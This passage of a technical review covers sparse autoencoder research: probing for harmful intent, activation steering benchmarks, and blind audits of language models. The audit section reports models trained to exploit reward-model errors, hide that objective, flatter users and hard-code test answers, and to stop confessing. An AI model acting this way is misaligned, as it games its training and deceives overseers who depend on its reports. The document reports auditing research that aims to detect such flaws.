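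Even so, neither study could show whether the fault was temporary. Smith and colleagues offered several possible explanations for their result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or its latents might represent the misleading features of the training prompts just as clearly as the useful ones. They guessed that several of these were true at once. Better training could fix an SAE that missed a concept, but it could not help if the model has no such concept. Smith and colleagues wrote that fundamental and fixable problems are extremely hard to tell apart. They therefore encouraged others to study the causes of particular failures and recommended against more work on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

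### What the probing test measured

Sam Marks, whose *Sparse Feature Circuits* had used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier, disputed the interpretation in an exchange that he copied into the post's comments. Nanda had said the work tested two of the early hopes for SAEs, that they would represent concepts crisply and that they would give a complete decomposition. Marks thought it tested neither. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, a claim about classifiers that he had never seen a strong reason to believe.

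Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason he changed his mind, and that his own team disagreed about how much it should count. But he still held that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks like detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were poor.

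Marks accepted that the SAEs' internal defects should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular. But he argued that losing to a linear probe should lower their opinion of the whole field of interpretability. He did not consider a probe an interpretability method when it is used only as a classifier, without anyone examining its direction, so its win suggests that the task needed less interpretability than people thought. A test he would consider fair is one where people read the latents' labels and decide which ones the probe may use.

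Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on a small scale. They took the eight most relevant latents for each of three tasks with covariate shift and had a language model rank them by how relevant their labels seemed. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the score on shifted prompts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. The gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to shifted prompts, which suggests that misleading latents were not the main problem. Three tasks are too few to settle this, and the ranking depended on a language model's reading of the labels.

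A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even a perfect SAE could lose to ordinary probes if the model represents the relevant concept at a layer other than the one tested, or if the task combines many concepts and the SAE probe may use only a few. A respondent conceded that testing a single layer favours ordinary probes, though probably not by much, and that the results matter little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering unknown features. Kantamneni and colleagues say in their paper that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

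Nobody in the exchange disputed the scores, so the two sides agree on more than it suggests. The experiments clearly support training a linear probe first when someone has labelled examples of both classes and wants a detector. They are weaker evidence about whether latents match the model's concepts, since a sparse autoencoder could lose to a probe for several reasons. They provide little evidence about whether sparse autoencoders help discover concepts, because the researchers chose every concept in advance.

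### Replications and partial reversals in 2026

Artificial data with known concepts helps with the question that Marks and Nanda left open. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on their artificial activations to detect each of the 4,096 most common planted concepts. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best type of SAE peaked at about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) Every target in this data is a real concept with its own direction, so a missing concept can't explain the SAEs' lower score. The SAEs had learned the concepts imperfectly. This supports Nanda's suspicion that the SAEs were poor, at least for artificial data, but it doesn't show whether harmful intent is a concept in Gemma.

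Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, try to say which part of an SAE is at fault. They first argue that linear probes have a weakness of their own. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a concept can be a direction in the activations and still be impossible to read off reliably with a linear rule. Suppose there are $m$ possible concepts, of which $k$ are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the number of dimensions needed for recovery is

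$$k \ln\frac{m}{k} \ \text{ (non-linear method)}, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k} \ \text{ (linear method)}$$

With a million concepts and 100 active at once, sparse methods need an estimated 920 dimensions and linear probes about 20,000. Many models have a few thousand, which is enough for sparse methods but too few for linear probes. Sparse methods should therefore have an advantage when familiar concepts occur in new combinations.

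In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, SAEs do not gain this advantage. An SAE's encoder computes the latents in one quick step learned from its training data. The researchers replaced the encoder with an older procedure that runs a new search for the best few latents for each activation. This did not close the gap when they used the SAE's own dictionary, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when they used the true dictionary on artificial data. They conclude that SAEs learn substantially wrong directions, and that learning good dictionaries at scale is the unsolved problem.

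On real activations, their search procedure with a separately learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on raw activations in Pythia-70M, a very small model. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat top-k SAEs on all eight datasets, which is a weaker result than beating probes. These results partly restore the case for sparse methods in general, but they are further evidence against SAEs as currently trained. The work is also an example of the research Smith and colleagues asked for, which investigates the cause of a single failure.

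Attempts to repair SAEs have narrowed the gap between SAE probes and probes on raw activations, but have not closed it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a changed training objective substantially improved SAE probes on out-of-distribution data, but probes on raw activations stayed ahead. The new type of SAE in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat other SAEs on SAEBench's sparse probing test at every setting tried. It beat them only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, so the SAEBench result alone would have given too optimistic a picture.

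Some positive results still hold because the studies tested a different question. Gallifant and colleagues, for instance, found in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, although those baselines used only one token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing the whole disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues to this difference. The studies also differ in which latents they use, how they combine tokens and what classifier they train, and no experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

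The more interesting case is detection without labeled examples of the target. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses only safe examples and flags whatever looks unusual. For one such method, using SAE latents instead of ordinary representations raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. A standard linear probe cannot be trained in this setting because it needs examples of both classes. Linear probes trained with labels score far above 0.806, so the result matters mainly when there are no unsafe examples to train on.

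Alignment researchers may often have a huge supply of normal behaviour and only a handful of confirmed cases of deception. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that earlier tests of data scarcity, including the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, shrank both classes together or made the rare class no rarer than 5%. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe, some on SAE latents, with between one and ten spam emails. Using 1,750 normal emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails improved the five best probes by 0.045 AUC on average. They acknowledge that spam is an easy concept, but the finding weakens one argument for SAEs, that labelled probes need many examples of the rare behaviour.

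The winning probe has limits too, because AUROC measures only how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and a working monitor also needs a threshold. If harmless prompts score 1 to 4 in one dataset and harmful ones score 5 to 9, a threshold of 4.5 separates them perfectly. If the ranges in another dataset are 5 to 7 and 8 to 12, the AUROC is still 1, but the same threshold flags every harmless prompt.

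*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a milder version of this. Probes for harmful requests, trained on the base versions of four model families, ranked prompts about as well on later versions of the same models. But their thresholds did not carry over between datasets, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. Smith and colleagues' linear probe ranked their test prompts almost perfectly, including harmless ones that looked alarming, but a developer using it would still have to choose a threshold and count the false alarms on their own traffic.

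## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A detection task shows whether a direction in a model's activations can be used to recognise something, but not whether the model's own computation depends on that direction. Steering tests this more directly, because researchers change the activations along the direction and look at what the model then writes.

The simplest way to get a direction for steering is *difference in means*. Researchers collect texts that contain a concept, such as baseball, and texts that do not, and record the model's activations at one layer. They average each group and subtract:

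$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ is the set of activations from texts with the concept, $H^-$ is the set from texts without it, and $v$ is the *steering vector*. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activation at each token:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) on baseball texts and (1, 1) on the others. Then $v$ is (2, 0), and a strength of 1.5 turns an activation of (0, 4) into (3, 4). The second entry stays the same because its average is the same in both groups. A strength that is too low has no visible effect, and one that is too high makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense.

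Steering with an SAE uses a latent's direction $d_i$ instead. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, researchers fix the latent's strength at $\alpha$ and rebuild the activation. They also add back the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latent changes. The result simplifies to

$$x' = x + \left(\alpha - f_i(x)\right) d_i$$

When the latent is inactive, $f_i(x)$ is zero and the formula is the same as the steering vector formula, so the two methods differ mainly in where the direction comes from. Difference in means needs labelled texts for each concept. An SAE supplies many directions at once, but somebody still has to work out which latent to use.

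### Early doubts about reliability

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) tested steering vectors for many behaviours on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, and found substantial limitations even on prompts similar to the training data. The effect varied greatly from prompt to prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews these results, reports that the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs.

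An average can hide such reversals. For example, if a vector raised the chance of the desired answer by 30 percentage points on seven prompts and lowered it by 20 points on three, its average effect would be +15 points. A researcher who saw only the average would think the vector works, but a developer who relied on it would make the behaviour worse in three cases out of ten.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the unreliability to the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" in a multiple-choice question. They also found that how well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. Some steering vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

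*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for producing steering vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples, and none was clearly best. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the differences between paired training activations were similar to one another, and Braun and colleagues suggest that it is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour. If so, a better method of computing the vector would not help with those behaviours.

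### How AxBench scores steering

These studies did not show how steering compares with other ways of controlling a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AxBench*, to make that comparison, and considered the 2024 reviews to have tested steering only at toy scale. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from labels that a language model had given to SAE latents. A language model also wrote the training and test texts for each concept.

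The steering test gives the model ordinary instructions that usually have nothing to do with the concept. The model should follow the instruction and still work the concept into its answer. An LLM judge then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

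$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring rule. In one example, they steered Gemma with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. In another, they steered with a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended sights in Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so the answer scored 0. An ordinary average would have been 1.

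The harmonic mean therefore penalises a method that steers so strongly that the model's answers no longer address the user's instruction. But the judge's prompt, as later researchers reproduced it, covers only whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction, so a wrong or unhelpful answer can still get a 2.

Each method could use a different steering strength for each concept. Wu and colleagues chose the strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

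### What AxBench found

In the main comparison, the prompting method has a language model write a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put this prompt before the instruction. *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights on texts containing the concept. *ReFT-r1*, which Wu and colleagues proposed, learns one direction from labelled texts and trains it jointly for detection and steering. The SAE method steers with the latent whose label supplied the concept. The table gives the average score over all settings, then the scores at two layers of the larger model.

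| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The averages cover two layers of each model, so they imply scores on the smaller model of about 0.71 for prompting and 0.64 for LoRA. Prompting's lead over LoRA was therefore small on the two-billion-parameter model and large on the nine-billion one. One plausible reason is that larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting but not the other methods. The SAE's score was very low on both models.

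Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.942, and the SAE latents had 0.695. When the researchers chose the latent for each concept by how well it detected the concept in labelled texts, rather than by the latent's own label, the SAE's score rose to 0.917. So for many concepts, the SAE contained a latent that could detect the concept, but the label was on a different latent.

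The same fix made almost no difference to steering. On the larger model, latents chosen with labelled texts scored 0.186 and 0.143, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the latents with matching labels.

The SAE results depend on the quality of the labels, as the paper notes. Taking every concept from an SAE label could help SAEs, because in principle the SAE had a latent for each concept, whereas a list written by somebody else would probably include concepts it lacked. It could also hurt them, because if a label was wrong, the SAE method steered towards one thing while the judge scored the output for another. The detection results show that many labels were poor, and the steering results show that finding a latent that responds to the right texts is not enough to steer well.

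### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

A few months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. A latent's label describes the texts that activate it, but activating the latent doesn't necessarily make the model write about the same concept. The paper distinguishes *input features*, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly influence the model's next words.

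Their method needs no labelled texts. They first compute which 20 tokens a latent's direction would promote if the model turned it directly into a prediction. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly and see whether the model now predicts one of those tokens. The *output score* is approximately

$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

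where $r$ is the best rank that any of the 20 tokens reaches, $p$ is that token's probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is almost 1 unless the rank is very low. In practice the score is close to the probability $p$.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately changed nothing related to the word, and amplifying it more made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 promoted words for hair and had an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

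Latents rarely had both high input scores and high output scores. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. This would explain why the latents that detected concepts best in AxBench were no better for steering.

Arad and colleagues then returned to the AxBench concepts for the nine-billion-parameter model and scored only latents above a threshold. With the strictest threshold, 0.1, the SAE scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

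The improvement is real but smaller than that comparison suggests. When Arad and colleagues ran the SAE method without the filter, it already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. About 30% of the total gain at layer 20, and about 75% at layer 31, therefore came from something other than the filter. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

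Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher starting point could come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their scoring, as they describe it, may be another cause. They averaged each of the three ratings over the test answers and then took the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer.

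The order can matter a lot. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's rule both answers score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2, even though neither answer both expressed the concept and followed the instruction. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's rule. How much of the difference the order explains is unknown.

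The filter also changes which concepts the latents' scores cover. In a random sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The share is probably lower at layers 20 and 31, where output scores tend to be higher, but the best steering scores came from a threshold ten times stricter. Arad and colleagues compared the surviving latents' scores with the other methods' AxBench scores on all the concepts. A user who needs a particular concept may find that its latent did not pass the filter, which leaves nothing to steer with.

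Even on these terms, the SAE beat ReFT-r1 only at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401. Arad and colleagues write that at layer 20 it reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA. The SAE reached 87% of the score of ReFT-r1, the best method at that layer that works on activations. Prompting scored above 1.07 at both layers.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

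Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the selection. Their data came from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their posts. They measured how well each latent's activity on a post predicted whether the post had each tag, using a version of the F1 score that treats every tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand. This penalizes false alarms heavily, so a latent that was active on many unrelated posts scored badly.

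They dropped tags with too few posts for a reliable match score. They also dropped latents with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each pair and scored the answers with the AxBench rule.

On several forums the SAE's average was about as high as the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues reported, but prompting remained ahead. Prompting is the simplest baseline, so the paper's title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, overstates the result. The title is defensible if it refers to difference in means, which scored 0.322 and 0.158 on this model in AxBench, but that comparison also has a problem, because the concepts were different.

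Here are the main differences between the two studies:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 SAE labels per layer | Stack Exchange tags that matched a latent well |
| Who wrote the labels | A language model | Forum users |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Sparsity | SAEs with labels on Neuronpedia, less sparse | About 10 active latents per token |
| Choosing the strength | Per concept, on half the instructions | Per latent, by cross-validation on 20 instructions |
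| LoRA score | Measured on these concepts | Copied from AxBench |

Wu and colleagues had already chosen the steering strength separately for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen understood AxBench to have used one strength for all latents, so they present tuning it for each latent as a change. The only difference is that they used more instructions. Sparsity does not explain the improvement either, because the scores hardly changed when Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the experiment with less sparse SAEs.

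The improvement therefore probably comes from the latents and their labels. In one control, 100 random latents with their original Neuronpedia labels got scores in the new set-up that were largely consistent with the low scores in AxBench, so the judge, the instructions and the choice of strength cannot be responsible for most of the gain. The latents chosen by the selection procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so better latents account for part of the gain.

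To avoid fitting their procedure to the test, they tuned it only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and kept layer 17 and the other four forums for checking.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the paper didn't train LoRA on the new concepts, which are Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the Neuronpedia concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long machine-written description of a latent. If prompting gained from easier concepts, LoRA might have gained too. Their procedure also keeps only concepts for which the SAE has a good latent, whereas AxBench did not choose concepts to suit LoRA.

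The result may also be specific to Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen report in an appendix that they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs.

### Doubts about the judge

Both replies depend on ratings from a language model acting as judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers in their data where the judge had apparently missed the concept. When they steered with a latent for the study of birds and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the steered model described him as a plain-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave 1 for fluency, 1 for the instruction and 0 for the concept, so the answer scored 0. If the judge had given 2 for the concept, the answer would have scored 1.2.

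A single 0 cancels the other ratings, so such mistakes can lower an average considerably. They might also affect some methods more than others, since a prompted model tends to mention the concept openly, while a steered one may bring it in indirectly.

To check for this kind of bias, Jørgensen and Hansen had Danish bachelor students rate some of the outputs. The students were somewhat more generous than the language model judge on some of the scores, but the judge showed no clear sign of favouring one method. The trial was small and could have missed a moderate bias. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest giving the judge a few rated examples, which the AxBench prompt lacks.

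A biased judge is unlikely to account for the whole gap between prompting and SAE latents in AxBench. Prompting scored more than five times as high on average, so the judge would have had to miss the concept in most of the successful SAE answers. But bias could easily change the order of methods with close scores, such as an SAE at 0.470 and ReFT-r1 at 0.401.

### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

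Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. They also concede that it is "undeniably important for most practical applications". The remarks are compatible because people make different claims for steering.

One claim is that steering is a good way to control what a model writes. Prompting is the right baseline for this claim because it is what a developer would otherwise use, and the fact that training has made it effective is no reason to exclude it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in products. Their scores fit that description. SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the gap between them must come from answers that were less fluent or strayed from the instruction.

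Another claim is that steering shows what a latent represents. If fixing the value of a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is stronger evidence for the label than the texts that activate the latent. Prompting is not a useful baseline for this claim, because asking a model to mention baseball reveals nothing about any particular latent. A better control would be to steer with random latents and check that they don't produce the same effect. An SAE could be useful for showing what latents represent even if prompting always scored higher at steering.

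A third set of uses requires control that prompting may be unable to provide. A *base model*, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may continue a prompt as if it were ordinary text. A researcher may also want to change something without mentioning it to the model. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested brings up the subject of testing, while steering can weaken the model's representation of a test without adding any words. Some developers have used steering this way in safety tests of released models. AxBench measures how well a method adds a named concept to an answer, so it provides little evidence about how well a method removes one.

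These uses show why researchers might need steering, but not why they would need SAEs to do it. Difference in means can also remove a concept or steer a base model, and it scored higher than the SAE latents in AxBench. The advantage of an SAE should be that it needs no labelled texts for each concept. Arad and colleagues keep this advantage because their output score needs only the model and the SAE, but Jørgensen and Hansen lose it by relying on posts that users have tagged. Even where it holds, the advantage may be small in practice, since Wu and colleagues had a language model write the labelled texts.

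Steering can also change how a model reasons. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a way to find latents that control reasoning strategies in models trained to reason at length before answering. The method keeps only the latents that make words typical of a strategy more likely, which eliminates over 99% of them, then ranks the rest by how well they control the strategy. The paper reports that this was over 15% more effective than existing methods, and that changing strategy could correct a model's reasoning, which raised accuracy by seven percentage points. Accuracy is a more useful measure than a judge's rating because people can check it without knowing about SAEs. This would be a strong result for SAEs if prompting the model to change its strategy, or steering with a vector from labelled examples, did not raise accuracy as much.

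### Later work on the same benchmark

Researchers continued to use AxBench after the first dispute. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five types on three language models and compared each SAE's interpretability on SAEBench with how well it steered on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen summarise the two measures as somewhat correlated, most clearly for JumpReLU SAEs with few active latents. In their own experiment, they did not find that sparsity mattered much. The studies used different SAEs and chose latents differently, so it is hard to say which finding would hold more widely.

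*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour, and consistently found that these were not the best for steering. This agrees with Arad and colleagues, who proposed a different remedy. The paper reports that latents pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe steered about as well as one another, and suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. This procedure uses the probe's labelled data, so it is closer to a supervised steering vector than to the original idea of an unsupervised dictionary.

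Steering results also depend on the range of strengths tested. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly researchers had to amplify each latent before the output changed. In a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested. A benchmark that tries a fixed range of strengths would count such latents as failures, though some might work at higher strengths. Arad and colleagues had found the most effective latents in the later layers, so the layers with the most effective latents can also have many that do not respond in the tested range.

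### What a shared benchmark decided

AxBench gave prompting and SAE steering the same starting concepts and scoring rule, which settled some questions. Neither reply claims that SAEs beat prompting at getting a concept into an answer. Both agree with Wu and colleagues that the SAE labels available in early 2025 were a poor guide to steering, and Jørgensen and Hansen reproduced the low scores that resulted from them. Prompting is the better choice for making a chat model mention baseball while it follows other instructions.

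The exchange did not settle how SAEs compare with the other methods that need training or act on activations. Each reply ran the SAE under new conditions and compared the result with older scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference in means. The new conditions were reasonable, since a latent with no effect on the output is a bad choice for steering and a wrong label makes the test meaningless. But each change also removed concepts that were hard for the SAE or replaced them with easier ones, and no similar change was made for the competing methods.

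In a more conclusive experiment, the researchers would fix the rule for choosing latents, then draw a new list of concepts that neither the SAE nor the rule had influenced. They would run every method on every concept with the same judge, and score the SAE as 0 wherever no latent passed the rule. This would measure how well each method serves a user who already has a concept in mind. Supporters could reasonably object that SAEs are meant to reveal which concepts a model has, so testing them on an outside list is unfair. But they would then be giving up steering towards chosen concepts as the reason to use SAEs, and would need a different test.

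In June 2026 Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, responded publicly with *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a joke song with one verse against SAEs and another against the causal methods that his own group favours. The song has no bearing on the scores, but its good humour suggests that people could disagree about the comparison without much hostility. But before anyone saw the scores, they had not agreed on which concepts and latents would count.

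## Blind audits and use in released models

In a *blind audit*, one team trains a hidden flaw into a language model, and other people try to find it with whatever methods they like. This avoids much of the argument about fair tests that followed AxBench. The flaw is a planted answer, as in the planted circuits and quirky models, but here the auditors do not know what kind of thing to look for.

Developers are in a similar position when they examine a new model before release, since they have no list of its flaws. An audit therefore tests discovery, which the probing tasks left out. Supporters and sceptics can also accept its success criterion beforehand, because the auditors either name the flaw or do not.

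### An audit with four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chat models using a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement and makes systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model began doing whatever it had learned reward models rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

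Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them could inspect its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, prompts designed to make the model misbehave, and analysis of the training data.

This is good evidence that auditors with enough access can find a hidden objective. It is much weaker evidence that SAEs help, because the teams that could use them also had the data, which included documents about the mistakes the model exploited. To separate the effects of the two, Marks and colleagues would have needed some teams with only the data and others with only the SAEs. Searching the data is a fair baseline, since developers have their own training data, but it would help less with a flaw that no document describes.

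### AuditBench

Audits by people are hard to repeat because an auditor who has learned the answer cannot redo the audit blind. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the auditor, which let them run thousands of audits. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the test answers.

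The researchers instilled each of 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations that showed it or with invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One form of this training used only answers that reveal nothing, and a stronger form also penalised confessions. The combinations gave 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any of the guesses described that behaviour. Each tool was tested in 16 runs on each suspect model.

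The most successful tools made the model write in unusual formats, without looking inside it. In *text completion*, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In *user sampling*, it writes the user's next message, and in *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools helped only in a "scaffolded" version, where another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the auditor received all the results.

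| Auditor's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or edit activations did best on models that had learned from documents and had only the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

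SAEs look better in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor found this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAE latents, the auditor succeeded in 8 runs, because latents about AI governance prompted it to ask the model about policy. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs on the same model, but a researcher who published only the improvement from SAEs over chat in this case would have a convincing success story.

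Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the auditor, by checking whether the raw output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the auditor, a mismatch the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool, and it never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the output was misleading, as when steering towards honesty made models falsely claim to misbehave. Sometimes the auditor saw the evidence but failed to interpret it. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about code.

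A judge who knows the answer can recognise a clue that an auditor would overlook, so scoring the output alone gives weaker evidence than completing an audit. A supporter of SAEs could reply that a more capable auditor would have understood the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

They also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because brief training on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in the activations that a gradually acquired flaw might not.

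### Turning activations into text

While SAE research was losing priority at Google DeepMind, other researchers were training language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. This work has become the next wave, and its first papers included audits.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on tasks far from its training data. For one task, they trained a model to get the user to guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word from that model's activations. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the strongest tools that use activations, but they did worse than the scaffolded prompting tools.

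Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) does not need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a passage of text $z$, and the *reconstructor* $R$ tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training makes the following loss small:

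$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \left[\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active latents. As with SAEs, the loss has no term for meaning, so $V$ and $R$ could in principle achieve a low error with a private code that means nothing to a reader. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of the text that produced the activation. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far during the main training.

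To check whether the explanations contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

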